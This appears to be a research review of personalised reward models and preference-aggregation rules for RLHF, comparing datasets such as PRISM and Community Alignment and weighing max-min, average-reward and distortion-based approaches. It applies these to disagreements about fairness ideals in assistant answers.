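Reward models that take the rater into account have beaten a single reward model by at most a few percentage points on real people's choices, and some have done worse. The advantage has reached 37 points on simulated raters, whose disagreements the researchers built in. The small gains on real choices don't show that people agree about fairness, because the available datasets weren't designed to reveal fairness ideals, and an average over all prompts gives little weight to the few that might reveal them.

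### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records which person gave each rating. Its participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries and recruited in late 2023. After a survey, each person had about six conversations with chatbots: two on any topic, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. They wrote their own prompts. In the first turn, they rated up to four answers from different language models, each on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The median participant judged 19 sets of answers.

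PRISM doesn't directly measure how often people disagree about the same answers, because they wrote their own prompts, but it does contain indirect evidence of disagreement. In the American sample, even the most popular of the 21 models received the top rating only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others. Some of this variation must come from the models, which can answer one prompt well and the next badly. But Kirk and colleagues also found that people's preferences differed even within clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?"

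Style, including formatting, length, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI", accounted for only 6 percent of the variance in scores. The other 94 percent includes the effects of topic, answer quality and noise as well as raters' values. As examples of noise, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored an identical answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The paper selected these cases for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common it is.

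### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 per person. Raters were told to use only their own opinions. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly, which PRISM seldom allows.

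Community Alignment's main innovation is how it produces answers, which is by asking a model for four that "represent diverse values". In a separate survey, the researchers had offered 15,000 people in the same countries a choice of answers to everyday prompts, where the answers expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within each country but little between countries. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched the values of only 41 percent of people. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

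Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of answers affects what a model can learn. For prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o pick the more traditional answer, either from PRISM's original answers or from a more diverse set, then trained a small Llama model on those choices with DPO. The trained model's responses were more traditional than the untrained model's 56 percent of the time with PRISM's original answers and 81 percent of the time with the more diverse ones.

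The same problem would affect fairness ideals. If both answers to the lottery question recommend 3 dollars each, a libertarian can only choose the better-written one, and the dataset will not record their ideal. But diverse answers help only if the prompts raise questions of fairness. The researchers excluded politics from the prompts they wrote in advance, although raters could bring it up in their own.

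### The same methods on people and on simulated raters

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that other teams had mostly tested on different data. Of its three datasets, only Reddit TL;DR has human raters, who choose between two summaries of a post. The study uses the five raters who made the most comparisons. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as raters, and P-SOUPS has six simulated raters with opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style.

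| Method | TL;DR: 5 people | Personal-LLM: 8 simulated | P-SOUPS: 6 simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| Separate model for each rater | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| Rater's code added to the prompt | 61% | 72% | 50% |
| Learned description of each rater | 68% | 88% | 86% |
| Hidden variable (Poddar and colleagues) | 64% | 74% | 62% |
| Transformer that reads examples | 59% | 81% | 51% |
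| Chatbot prompted with similar past choices | 49% | 51% | 48% |

The best method learns a description of each rater along with a shared reward model. It beat the single model by 37 points on P-SOUPS but by only 4 on real raters. The 4-point gain also required a lot of data. On TL;DR, the method was 2 points worse than the single model with 1,000 training comparisons and did better only with 10,000. The reward model the researchers started with was right 65 percent of the time before it was trained on any of these raters' choices.

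The gains were much larger with the simulated raters in Personal-LLM than with the people in TL;DR, and the amount of disagreement doesn't fully explain this gap. At least 30 percent of raters opposed the majority in 27 percent of the TL;DR comparisons, but in only 16 percent of those in Personal-LLM. A likely reason for the gap is that simulated raters never contradict themselves, so a model can learn all of their disagreement. Some of the disagreement between people is noise that no model can predict.

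*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports results on "PRISM", but GPT-4o generated the preferences by playing 1,500 people based on their real profiles. This tests whether a method can recover the preferences that GPT-4o attributes to those people, which may differ from their own.

### Many raters with few comparisons each

Most users of an assistant will never make thousands of comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods under more realistic conditions, with 1,287 people from PRISM and 40 from TL;DR. The models were trained on the choices of half of these people, the "seen" raters. The other half, the "unseen" raters, supplied comparisons only after training, 50 each on TL;DR and about three conversations' worth each on PRISM. The TL;DR figures below come from models trained on 150 comparisons per seen rater.

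| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| Blend of a few prototypes (PAL) | 61.7% | 61.4% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| Shared features (LoRe) | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Hidden variable (Poddar and colleagues) | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Transformer that reads examples | 64.2% | 64.2% | 68.5% | 68.6% |
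| Written profile of the rater | 64.3% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.8% | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

Cai and colleagues train their model by searching for starting weights that need only a small adjustment to fit a new person. Their method did best, but it beat the single model by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, and they had more reason to tune it well than the methods they compared it with. Accuracy typically varied by 0.4 to 1.2 points depending on which people were in each half, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

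PAL, which treats each rater as a blend of a few typical raters, had the lowest accuracy on both datasets. It is the only method here that resembles a mixture. Its result is weak evidence against mixtures in general, because none of these comparisons included a mixture model fitted by expectation-maximisation.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduced the method that writes a profile of each rater. In its own tests on PRISM and on users of the website Chatbot Arena, the profiles clearly improved a prompted language model's predictions but improved reward models only slightly. Many people had made too few choices for a useful profile.

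### Does information about the rater help at all?

A personalised model can outperform a single model for reasons unrelated to the rater, such as better training settings. Eldagla and colleagues checked for this by splitting each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part. After training, they set the personal part to zero and measured how much accuracy changed.

On 200 English-speaking raters from Community Alignment, the base reward model was right 64 percent of the time and the new model, which adds personal weights for each rater, was right 67 percent of the time. Removing the personal weights changed the result by less than a tenth of a point, so nearly all of the gain came from what the raters had in common. Predicting a person's choices with someone else's weights also worked about as well as using their own. Lack of data is an unlikely reason that personal weights didn't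 help, because the median rater had compared 225 pairs of answers and the result was the same for those with at least 250. LoRe, which Eldagla and colleagues trained on the same data, scored 3 points below the base model. It had memorised its training comparisons, getting 99.5 percent of them right but only 61 percent of new ones.

They then tested whether their method could find disagreement when it exists, by altering the PRISM data so that half the raters preferred one direction in the model's internal representation of the answers and the other half preferred the opposite direction. Accuracy rose from 54 to about 83 percent. The method can therefore detect two opposed groups if their disagreement is strong and affects every comparison. Differences in fairness ideals would be much harder to detect, because they affect only the few comparisons that involve luck or merit.

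### Raters in the minority

The clearest results on minorities come from simulated raters. One of the eight raters in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. The single reward model and the hidden-variable method each predicted 35 percent of this rater's choices, which is worse than guessing. A separate model for that rater predicted 71 percent, and the transformer that reads examples predicted 81 percent. The method with the highest average across raters predicted only 57 percent, so the best method on average may not be the best for a minority.

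The transformer also adapted well to new simulated raters. With 30 comparisons from each, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the single model. No method tested on PRISM improved nearly as much with real people.

Cai and colleagues report accuracy for the tenth of PRISM raters whom each method predicted worst. Their own method was right about 38 percent of the time for this group, and the other methods did worse. Much of this could be luck rather than the models systematically getting a minority's views backwards. If a model were right 65 percent of the time for everyone and each person supplied 15 test comparisons, the worst-predicted tenth would still average about 43 percent by chance. To identify a real minority, researchers would have to select people on one set of choices and measure accuracy on another.

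### Safety and the quality of answers

Dong and colleagues warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of safety and reasoning ability when a reward model adapts to individuals. They measured it with RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The starting model was right on 92 percent of the safety questions. After training on P-SOUPS, separate models for each rater averaged 82 percent, while a single model trained on the same data fell to 70 percent. After training on TL;DR, the separate models scored 93 percent and the single model 87 percent. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from training on these datasets rather than from personalisation.

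Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better answers either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by their accuracy on several benchmarks and by how well they worked for selecting answers or training a policy. For a benchmark based on PRISM, the rank correlations were only 0.09 and 0.14. They were higher for the paper's own benchmark, at 0.26 and 0.37, but still weak. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models trained to judge personalised answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how high such a correlation can go.

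### How an average can hide a large gain

Suppose 2 percent of the comparisons in a test are about the lottery question, raters hold the ideals in the American proportions used earlier, and each rater goes against their ideal 10 percent of the time. The single model always ranks the equal split first, while a conditional model ranks by each rater's ideal. On all other prompts, both models are right 65 percent of the time.

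| | Share of the test | Single model | Conditional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery question, all raters | 2% | 61.4% | 90% |
| Lottery question, libertarians only | 0.7% | 10% | 90% |
| All other prompts | 98% | 65% | 65% |
| Whole test | 100% | 64.9% | 65.5% |

The conditional model goes from nearly always wrong to nearly always right about libertarians, but its overall accuracy rises by only 0.6 points, about the same gain that Cai and colleagues found on PRISM. A model that had learned nothing about fairness but was slightly better at predicting who likes short answers could have the same overall accuracy. Reporting accuracy on the lottery question separately would distinguish the two models.

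### No direct test of fairness ideals

There seems to be no preference dataset whose raters also took part in an experiment that measured their fairness ideals. The closest is probably *Whose Preferences?* (2024), which collected judgements from 1,000 annotators along with their politics and demographics. The annotators judged whether it is fair to treat two similar online comments differently when the comments mention different social groups. This is a question of algorithmic fairness, so the answers don't show which annotators think people should keep money they won by luck. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how people and models divide resources and found that they choose differently, but the people were not rating AI answers.

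Existing results show that current methods can separate raters with strong, consistent and opposite preferences, but that they find little disagreement of this kind in PRISM or Community Alignment. These results can't show whether egalitarian, meritocratic and libertarian raters exist in these datasets.

Adding a survey question about fairness might not be enough, because in PRISM, what people said they valued in an assistant before the conversations was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. In a better test, people would act as spectators and divide money between other people in several luck and merit cases, then compare chatbot answers about similar cases some weeks later. Researchers could train single, mixture and conditional models on those comparisons and report accuracy for each ideal, separately on luck and merit prompts. Results for meritocrats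 alone would do little to distinguish the models, because a single model trained on a typical American or Norwegian pool should already rank the answers as meritocrats do.

Until someone runs such a test, the comparison between the three approaches combines results on people with what the theory and simulations suggest:

| Approach | Data needed | Fit to real raters | Treatment of minorities | Main failure |
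|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Comparisons, which can be anonymous | 64% on PRISM, and hard to beat | The majority's answer wins when there are two options | Treats principled disagreement as noise |
| Mixture of reward models | Several linked comparisons per rater | 62% on PRISM for the one similar method tested | A group gets its own rewards if it is large and distinct enough to find | Finds groups based on style, or none at all |
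| Conditional reward model | Linked comparisons for training, plus some from each new rater | 63–65% on PRISM; up to 4 points above a single model on TL;DR, with thousands of comparisons | Can follow one person's view if their comparisons reveal it | Ignores the rater, or overfits a few choices |

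## What should an assistant do when the fairness ideals conflict?

A developer who knows what each group of raters prefers still needs an aggregation rule, which turns the groups' preferences into one decision about what the assistant should say. If egalitarians want a lottery winner to share the money and libertarians want the winner to keep it, one recommendation can't suit both. For questions about two strangers, the meritocratic division is often a defensible compromise. If the answer affects people other than the user, simply following the user's own ideal is hard to justify, and the assistant should at least explain which view of fairness its recommendation depends on.

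### Points for each group

Suppose an assistant answers both versions of the question about the 6 dollars, and each group gets one point for each answer that matches its fairness ideal.

| Assistant's answers | Egalitarians | Meritocrats | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split in both versions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal split only after the lottery | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger share in both versions | 0 | 1 | 2 |
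| Equal split only after the contest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The max-min rule makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues took it from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,]$$

where rᵤ is the reward function of group u and the average also runs over the prompts.

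Egalitarians and libertarians disagree about both versions, so their points always add up to 2. This means no set of answers can give every group more than 1 point. The meritocratic answers reach this limit by giving egalitarians and libertarians 1 point each, and they also match what meritocrats want in both versions.

A single reward model trained on American or Norwegian raters should rank the answers the same way. It can therefore produce a defensible compromise while misrepresenting the raters, most of whom are not meritocrats. A model trained on a pool with a libertarian majority would not produce this compromise.

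### When libertarians are the majority

In an invented population, 55 percent are libertarians, 25 percent are meritocrats and 20 percent are egalitarians. After a lottery, 55 percent prefer the larger share, and after a contest 80 percent do. The table shows the points under several rules, assuming everyone cares equally about both questions.

| Rule | Equal split after a lottery | Equal split after a contest | Egalitarians | Meritocrats | Libertarians | Average per person |
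|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | never | never | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.35 |
| Average reward | never | never | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.35 |
| Max-min | always | never | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| In proportion to support | 45% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.65 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Each user's own ideal | depends on the user | depends on the user | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Max-min gives egalitarians 1 point instead of the 0 they get under majority rule. Compared with majority rule, each libertarian loses a point, but everyone else gains one, so the average drops only from 1.35 to 1.25.

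Average reward gives the same result as majority rule here only because everyone's preferences are equally strong. If egalitarians and meritocrats cared at least 23 percent more about the lottery question than libertarians did, the equal split would have the highest average reward.

Following each user's ideal looks best by far, but the table measures only how satisfied users are with the answers they receive and leaves out the two workers.

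### Average reward or the worst-off group?

The classic argument for average reward is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies it to reward models. The theorem assumes that each person's choices between risky options follow the axioms of expected utility, that society's choices follow them too and treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

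Supporters of max-min can reject the assumption about society. Giving the egalitarian answers to both questions leaves libertarians with 0 points, and giving the libertarian answers leaves egalitarians with 0, so max-min ranks these options equally. A coin toss between them gives every group 1 point on average, so max-min ranks the toss above both. This violates expected utility, under which a toss between two equally good options can't be better than both. But many people think tossing a coin is fairer than picking a side.

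Shirali and colleagues have a more technical objection to max-min. Adding 10 to all of the egalitarians' rewards changes none of their predicted choices, but then they never count as the worst-off group. We therefore can't tell from the choices which group is worst off. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of rewards ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Shirali and colleagues see no good reason to weight people unequally.

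Measuring everyone's reward from a common starting point solves this problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's welfare as how much better they do than if the model chose between the two answers at random, so adding the same amount to all of someone's rewards doesn't change their welfare. A developer can set a minimum for each person or group, called a welfare floor, and maximise average reward subject to it. Max-min is the special case in which the floor is as high as possible.

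In the example, random answers give every group 1 point. If every group must get at least that much, the meritocratic answers have the highest average. If the minimum were half a point, the assistant would recommend the equal split in half of the lottery questions and none of the contest questions, for an average of 1.30.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also connect the two rules. They first estimate a reward function for each of N people and then combine the rewards with the formula

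$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

Park and colleagues define the result at α = 0 as the average reward. As α falls towards minus infinity, the formula gives increasing weight to the person with the lowest reward, and in the limit it becomes max-min. They chose this family because it satisfies six axioms from social choice theory, including that everyone counts equally. They also proved that the policy's shortfall under the chosen rule shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per person, and that in the worst case no method can shrink it much faster.

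If we apply the formula to the total points in the invented population, the libertarian answers win when α is between −0.41 and 0, and the meritocratic answers win when α is below −0.41. We can't tell from the raters' comparisons which α is right, so the developer has to decide how much extra weight to give the worst-off.

The result also depends on whether the developer adds up each person's points across the two questions before applying the rule. Park and colleagues combine people's rewards for one conversation at a time. If the two questions come up in separate conversations, each person's reward is either 0 or 1, and the formula follows the majority at every finite α. Under max-min applied to one question at a time, the assistant would toss a coin in both versions, since that gives each side half a point on average. Meritocrats would then get 1 point instead of 2, and nobody would gain.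 The developer can find the compromise only by applying the rule to both questions together.

Max-min is also sensitive to very small groups. Suppose 1 percent of people want equal shares only after a contest. The meritocratic answers give them 0 points. To give every group 1 point, the assistant would have to toss a coin in both versions, so every meritocrat would lose a point for the sake of the 1 percent. Someone therefore has to decide which groups count, and an algorithm that finds groups in the data can't make that decision.

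### How far training can fall short of the average

Even a developer who wants the highest average reward may not get it, because comparisons show little about how much people care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method's policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

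Their model puts utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the utility gap multiplied by a number b. The higher b is, the more reliably people choose the answer they like better. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 at b = 1, where someone picks the best answer over the worst 73 percent of the time, and 2.53 at b = 5, where they do so 99 percent of the time. The loss grows with reliability because occasional slips reveal which preferences are weak.

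An example with b = 5 shows where the loss comes from. About 20 percent of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 80 percent give the special answer 0 and the others 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority picks it 38 percent of the time because they care little about the difference. Overall, the special answer wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The special answer's average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but this difference doesn't show up in the comparison data.

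Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of standard RLHF can be about twice the lowest achievable level when people are very reliable. With a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with b. The limit can force a choice between two answers that raters seldom compared with each other, so their scores mostly reflect how each did against a third answer that the policy can hardly use. DPO has the same distortion.

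Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than fitting a score to each answer. In the earlier example with a clumsy draft, a standard reward model ranked the well-written libertarian case first. Nash learning would choose the equal split, because it beat each of the other answers 64.2 percent of the time.

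Low distortion doesn't protect minorities, because the measure depends only on the average. In the invented population, the libertarian answers have the highest average, so their ratio is 1, even though egalitarians get nothing. The max-min answers have a ratio of 1.08.

In a direct reply from October, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to groups. They let the policy give different answers to different users, based on information such as their settings. They compare each group's result with the best single policy for that group, and their algorithm matches the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. It still needs only one comparison per person. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion can approach 1, which would suit groups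 defined by fairness ideals. If the information about users doesn't help predict their preferences, the original limit applies again.

They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison for each person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case for personalisation, though, because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else.

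### Answering in proportion to support

An assistant could give each answer in proportion to how many people support it. This is equivalent to picking a rater at random for each question and answering as that person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF has the same average effect on each person's welfare as this random choice, if training and use involve the same mix of questions and the policy doesn't exaggerate the score gaps.

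Random selection gives raters no reason to lie, since a person's report matters only if the draw picks them. Other rules are easier to manipulate. Park and colleagues give an example in which raters divide 100 percent between two answers, and a version of max-min takes the lowest percentage for each answer and rescales. Suppose everyone but one person puts 20 percent on letting a lottery winner keep the money and 80 percent on the equal split, while the last person honestly favors 60 and 40. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33 and 67. If the last person claims 87 and 13 instead, the result is about 60 and 40, which is what that person wanted. This is true however many other raters there are.

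Park and colleagues propose charging each labeler for the harm their report does to the others, which makes honesty the best strategy. They suggest a government could do this through taxes, or a company through payments to labelers. This would be awkward with ordinary paid raters, who would earn less for holding an unusual view.

Under proportional answering, a user who asked the same question twice could get opposite advice, and neither answer would mention the disagreement. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random selection can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible average welfare, because it usually favors a majority that hardly cares over a minority that cares a great deal. They found no such extreme case in their four datasets.

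Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters from one of those datasets, Community Alignment, and simulated the effects of several rules. Average reward, pooled RLHF and random selection each left some raters worse off than random answers would have. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because meeting the floors of a small number of raters reduced the welfare of everyone else. The analysis describes each rater's preferences using 15 features of the answers, so it may miss preferences that those features don't capture, including views about luck and merit.

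### Setting out several views

The assistant could also describe the main views and let the user decide. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish between covering the range of views people hold, matching how common each view is, and following a view that someone specifies. A model can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, an assistant that gives the equal split to 45 percent of users matches the invented population, but no user sees both sides.

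*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that voting rules that elect several winners, like those for committees, could select a few answers that together represent the raters. The assistant could then combine these answers in a list. For the lottery question, it might say that many people would share the money equally because neither worker earned it, while others would leave the money where it is because nobody did anything wrong.

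A list still involves choices. It can give the same space to a view held by 55 percent and one held by 20 percent, and it might leave out the moderates who prefer 4 and 2. It may also include views that hardly anyone holds, which is why Wu and Bodhwani want evidence that people support the views listed. Of the 29 works that met their criteria for a clear aim and a real human reference group, only four tested whether a model covers people's views, and none did so separately by country or subgroup.

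Users often want a recommendation. An assistant can give one and say what it depends on: "I'd split the money equally, because a lottery decided who got it. If you think people should keep what they win, you'd leave the money where it is." If the user hasn't said what caused the inequality, the assistant should ask, since a meritocrat's answer depends on the cause.

### Does every rule already assume a view of fairness?

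Choosing a rule raises the same kind of disagreement the rule was meant to settle. Max-min favours the worst-off, average reward lets large gains for some outweigh losses for others, and majority rule ignores how much anyone loses. If the invented population voted on the rule, the libertarians could choose majority rule because it gives them 2 points. Voting first on how to hold that vote would raise the same disagreement again.

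Social choice theory offers no neutral way to resolve the conflict. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three respected voting methods each produce a different winner. They also discuss Arrow's theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result.

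This matters less for the lottery question by itself, because most people's rankings of 3-3, 4-2 and 6-0 fit on a line from more to less equal, and rankings of this kind never produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Problems return when the rule has to cover several questions. If 49 percent are egalitarians, 49 percent are libertarians and 2 percent want equal shares only after a contest, separate majority votes on the lottery and contest versions produce the answers of the 2 percent, and everyone else disagrees with one of those answers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, except in simple cases, no rule can meet six conditions at once, including counting people anonymously, deciding each issue only from views on that issue, and always reaching a consistent overall judgement.

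The best reply is that no rule is neutral, but the choice is not arbitrary, because we can reject some rules without taking sides. For example, tossing a coin between the egalitarian and libertarian answers gives each of the standard groups 1 point, while the meritocratic answers give meritocrats 2 points and the other groups still get 1. People with any of the three ideals can agree that giving the meritocratic answers is better than tossing the coin.

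A view about dividing money also differs from a view about how much each person's opinion should count. Someone who thinks lottery winners should keep their money can consistently want an assistant to take egalitarians seriously. People often accept a procedure even when they lose, especially if they agreed to it before knowing the result.

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in pooled training, each group's weight depends on who joins the rater pool, so a developer who doesn't choose a rule still ends up with one. Their method makes the consequences explicit, but it also gives power to whoever sets the weights and floors, and they leave open who that should be. This argument justifies publishing the rule and letting people challenge it, but it doesn't prove that max-min, or any other rule, is correct.

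### When the answer affects other people

Suppose a manager asks an assistant how to divide two bonuses among ten employees. One bonus comes from a contract that an employee landed by luck, and the other from a project on which one employee did much better work than the others. The assistant knows from earlier conversations that the manager is a libertarian. Four of the employees are egalitarians, five are meritocrats and one is a libertarian.

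If the assistant follows the manager's ideal, it recommends the larger share for the lucky employee and for the productive one. The manager gets 2 points and the employees average 0.7. The meritocratic answers would give the manager 1 point and the employees an average of 1.5. Following the manager's ideal would score higher on user satisfaction, because the manager is the only user.

Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap. It concerns how much users value the answers they receive, so the employees would count only as far as the manager cares about them. Conitzer and colleagues argue that, ideally, the preferences of everyone an AI system affects would count. For the bonuses, that includes the employees.

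However, there are good reasons not to let the assistant overrule the manager. The manager is responsible for the decision and may know about contracts or promises that settle it. The assistant usually doesn't know what the employees think, and guessing from their country or politics would be unreliable. It also gives advice, which the manager can reject. If it gave every manager the same meritocratic advice, it could push many workplaces towards one view of fairness.

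The assistant can reasonably help the manager while pointing out the disagreement. It could ask how each bonus came about, explain that some employees may object to rewarding luck, and suggest agreeing on a rule with the staff before the next results are known. If the manager states a preference, the assistant can work out what it implies. It shouldn't silently infer the manager's ideal from a stored profile and present the result as simply fair. Personalisation is easier to justify when users are dividing their own money or want help expressing their own view.

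The employees' objections may also concern the whole pattern of bonuses. Someone might want men and women to receive similar bonuses for similar work across the company, a goal that no single bonus can satisfy or violate. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call such priorities inseparable, because what they imply in one case depends on what happens in others. They prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the most strongly inseparable priorities at all, even if researchers know that people may hold them.

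### Written principles instead of fitted preferences

A written principle can state such a priority directly, for example that similar work should receive similar pay, or that the assistant should not use a user's inferred ideal when advising on other people's money. It can cover situations that no rater has seen, and it doesn't change when clumsy drafts appear in the comparisons. The employees could read it and object, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model.

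Constitutional AI is one way to train a model on principles that people write. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a language model revises its answers to fit principles from a list. A model then compares two answers using some of the principles, and its probability of choosing each answer becomes training data for a reward model.

The main weakness is that people with different ideals can agree on a principle's wording but interpret it differently. Everyone could accept "Divide money fairly", but it wouldn't settle how to divide the money. "Reward performance but share the effects of luck" does settle the two-worker case, but only by adopting the meritocratic ideal. Someone also has to choose the principles. Conitzer and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI said they wrote theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and that later work has asked members of the public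 for input. Asking the public brings back the problem of combining different views, though the views are then combined openly.

Developers can also combine principles with ratings. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. They would also let people say that they are torn or indifferent, which in simulations greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating principles as voters. Raters would judge how well each answer satisfies each principle on a fixed list, and the system would learn a separate score for each principle and a way to combine the scores. For the 6 dollars, the list might include sharing equally, rewarding performance and leaving people's holdings alone. The weight of each principle would then be explicit, and the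 developer would have to defend it.

On contested questions about fairness, written principles are easiest to justify when they govern how the assistant handles disagreement: when it asks about causes, when it sets out several views, and whose interests it considers. People with different ideals are more likely to agree on these rules than on what should happen to the 6 dollars. Ratings are still useful for judging whether an answer is clear, accurate and fair to the views it describes.
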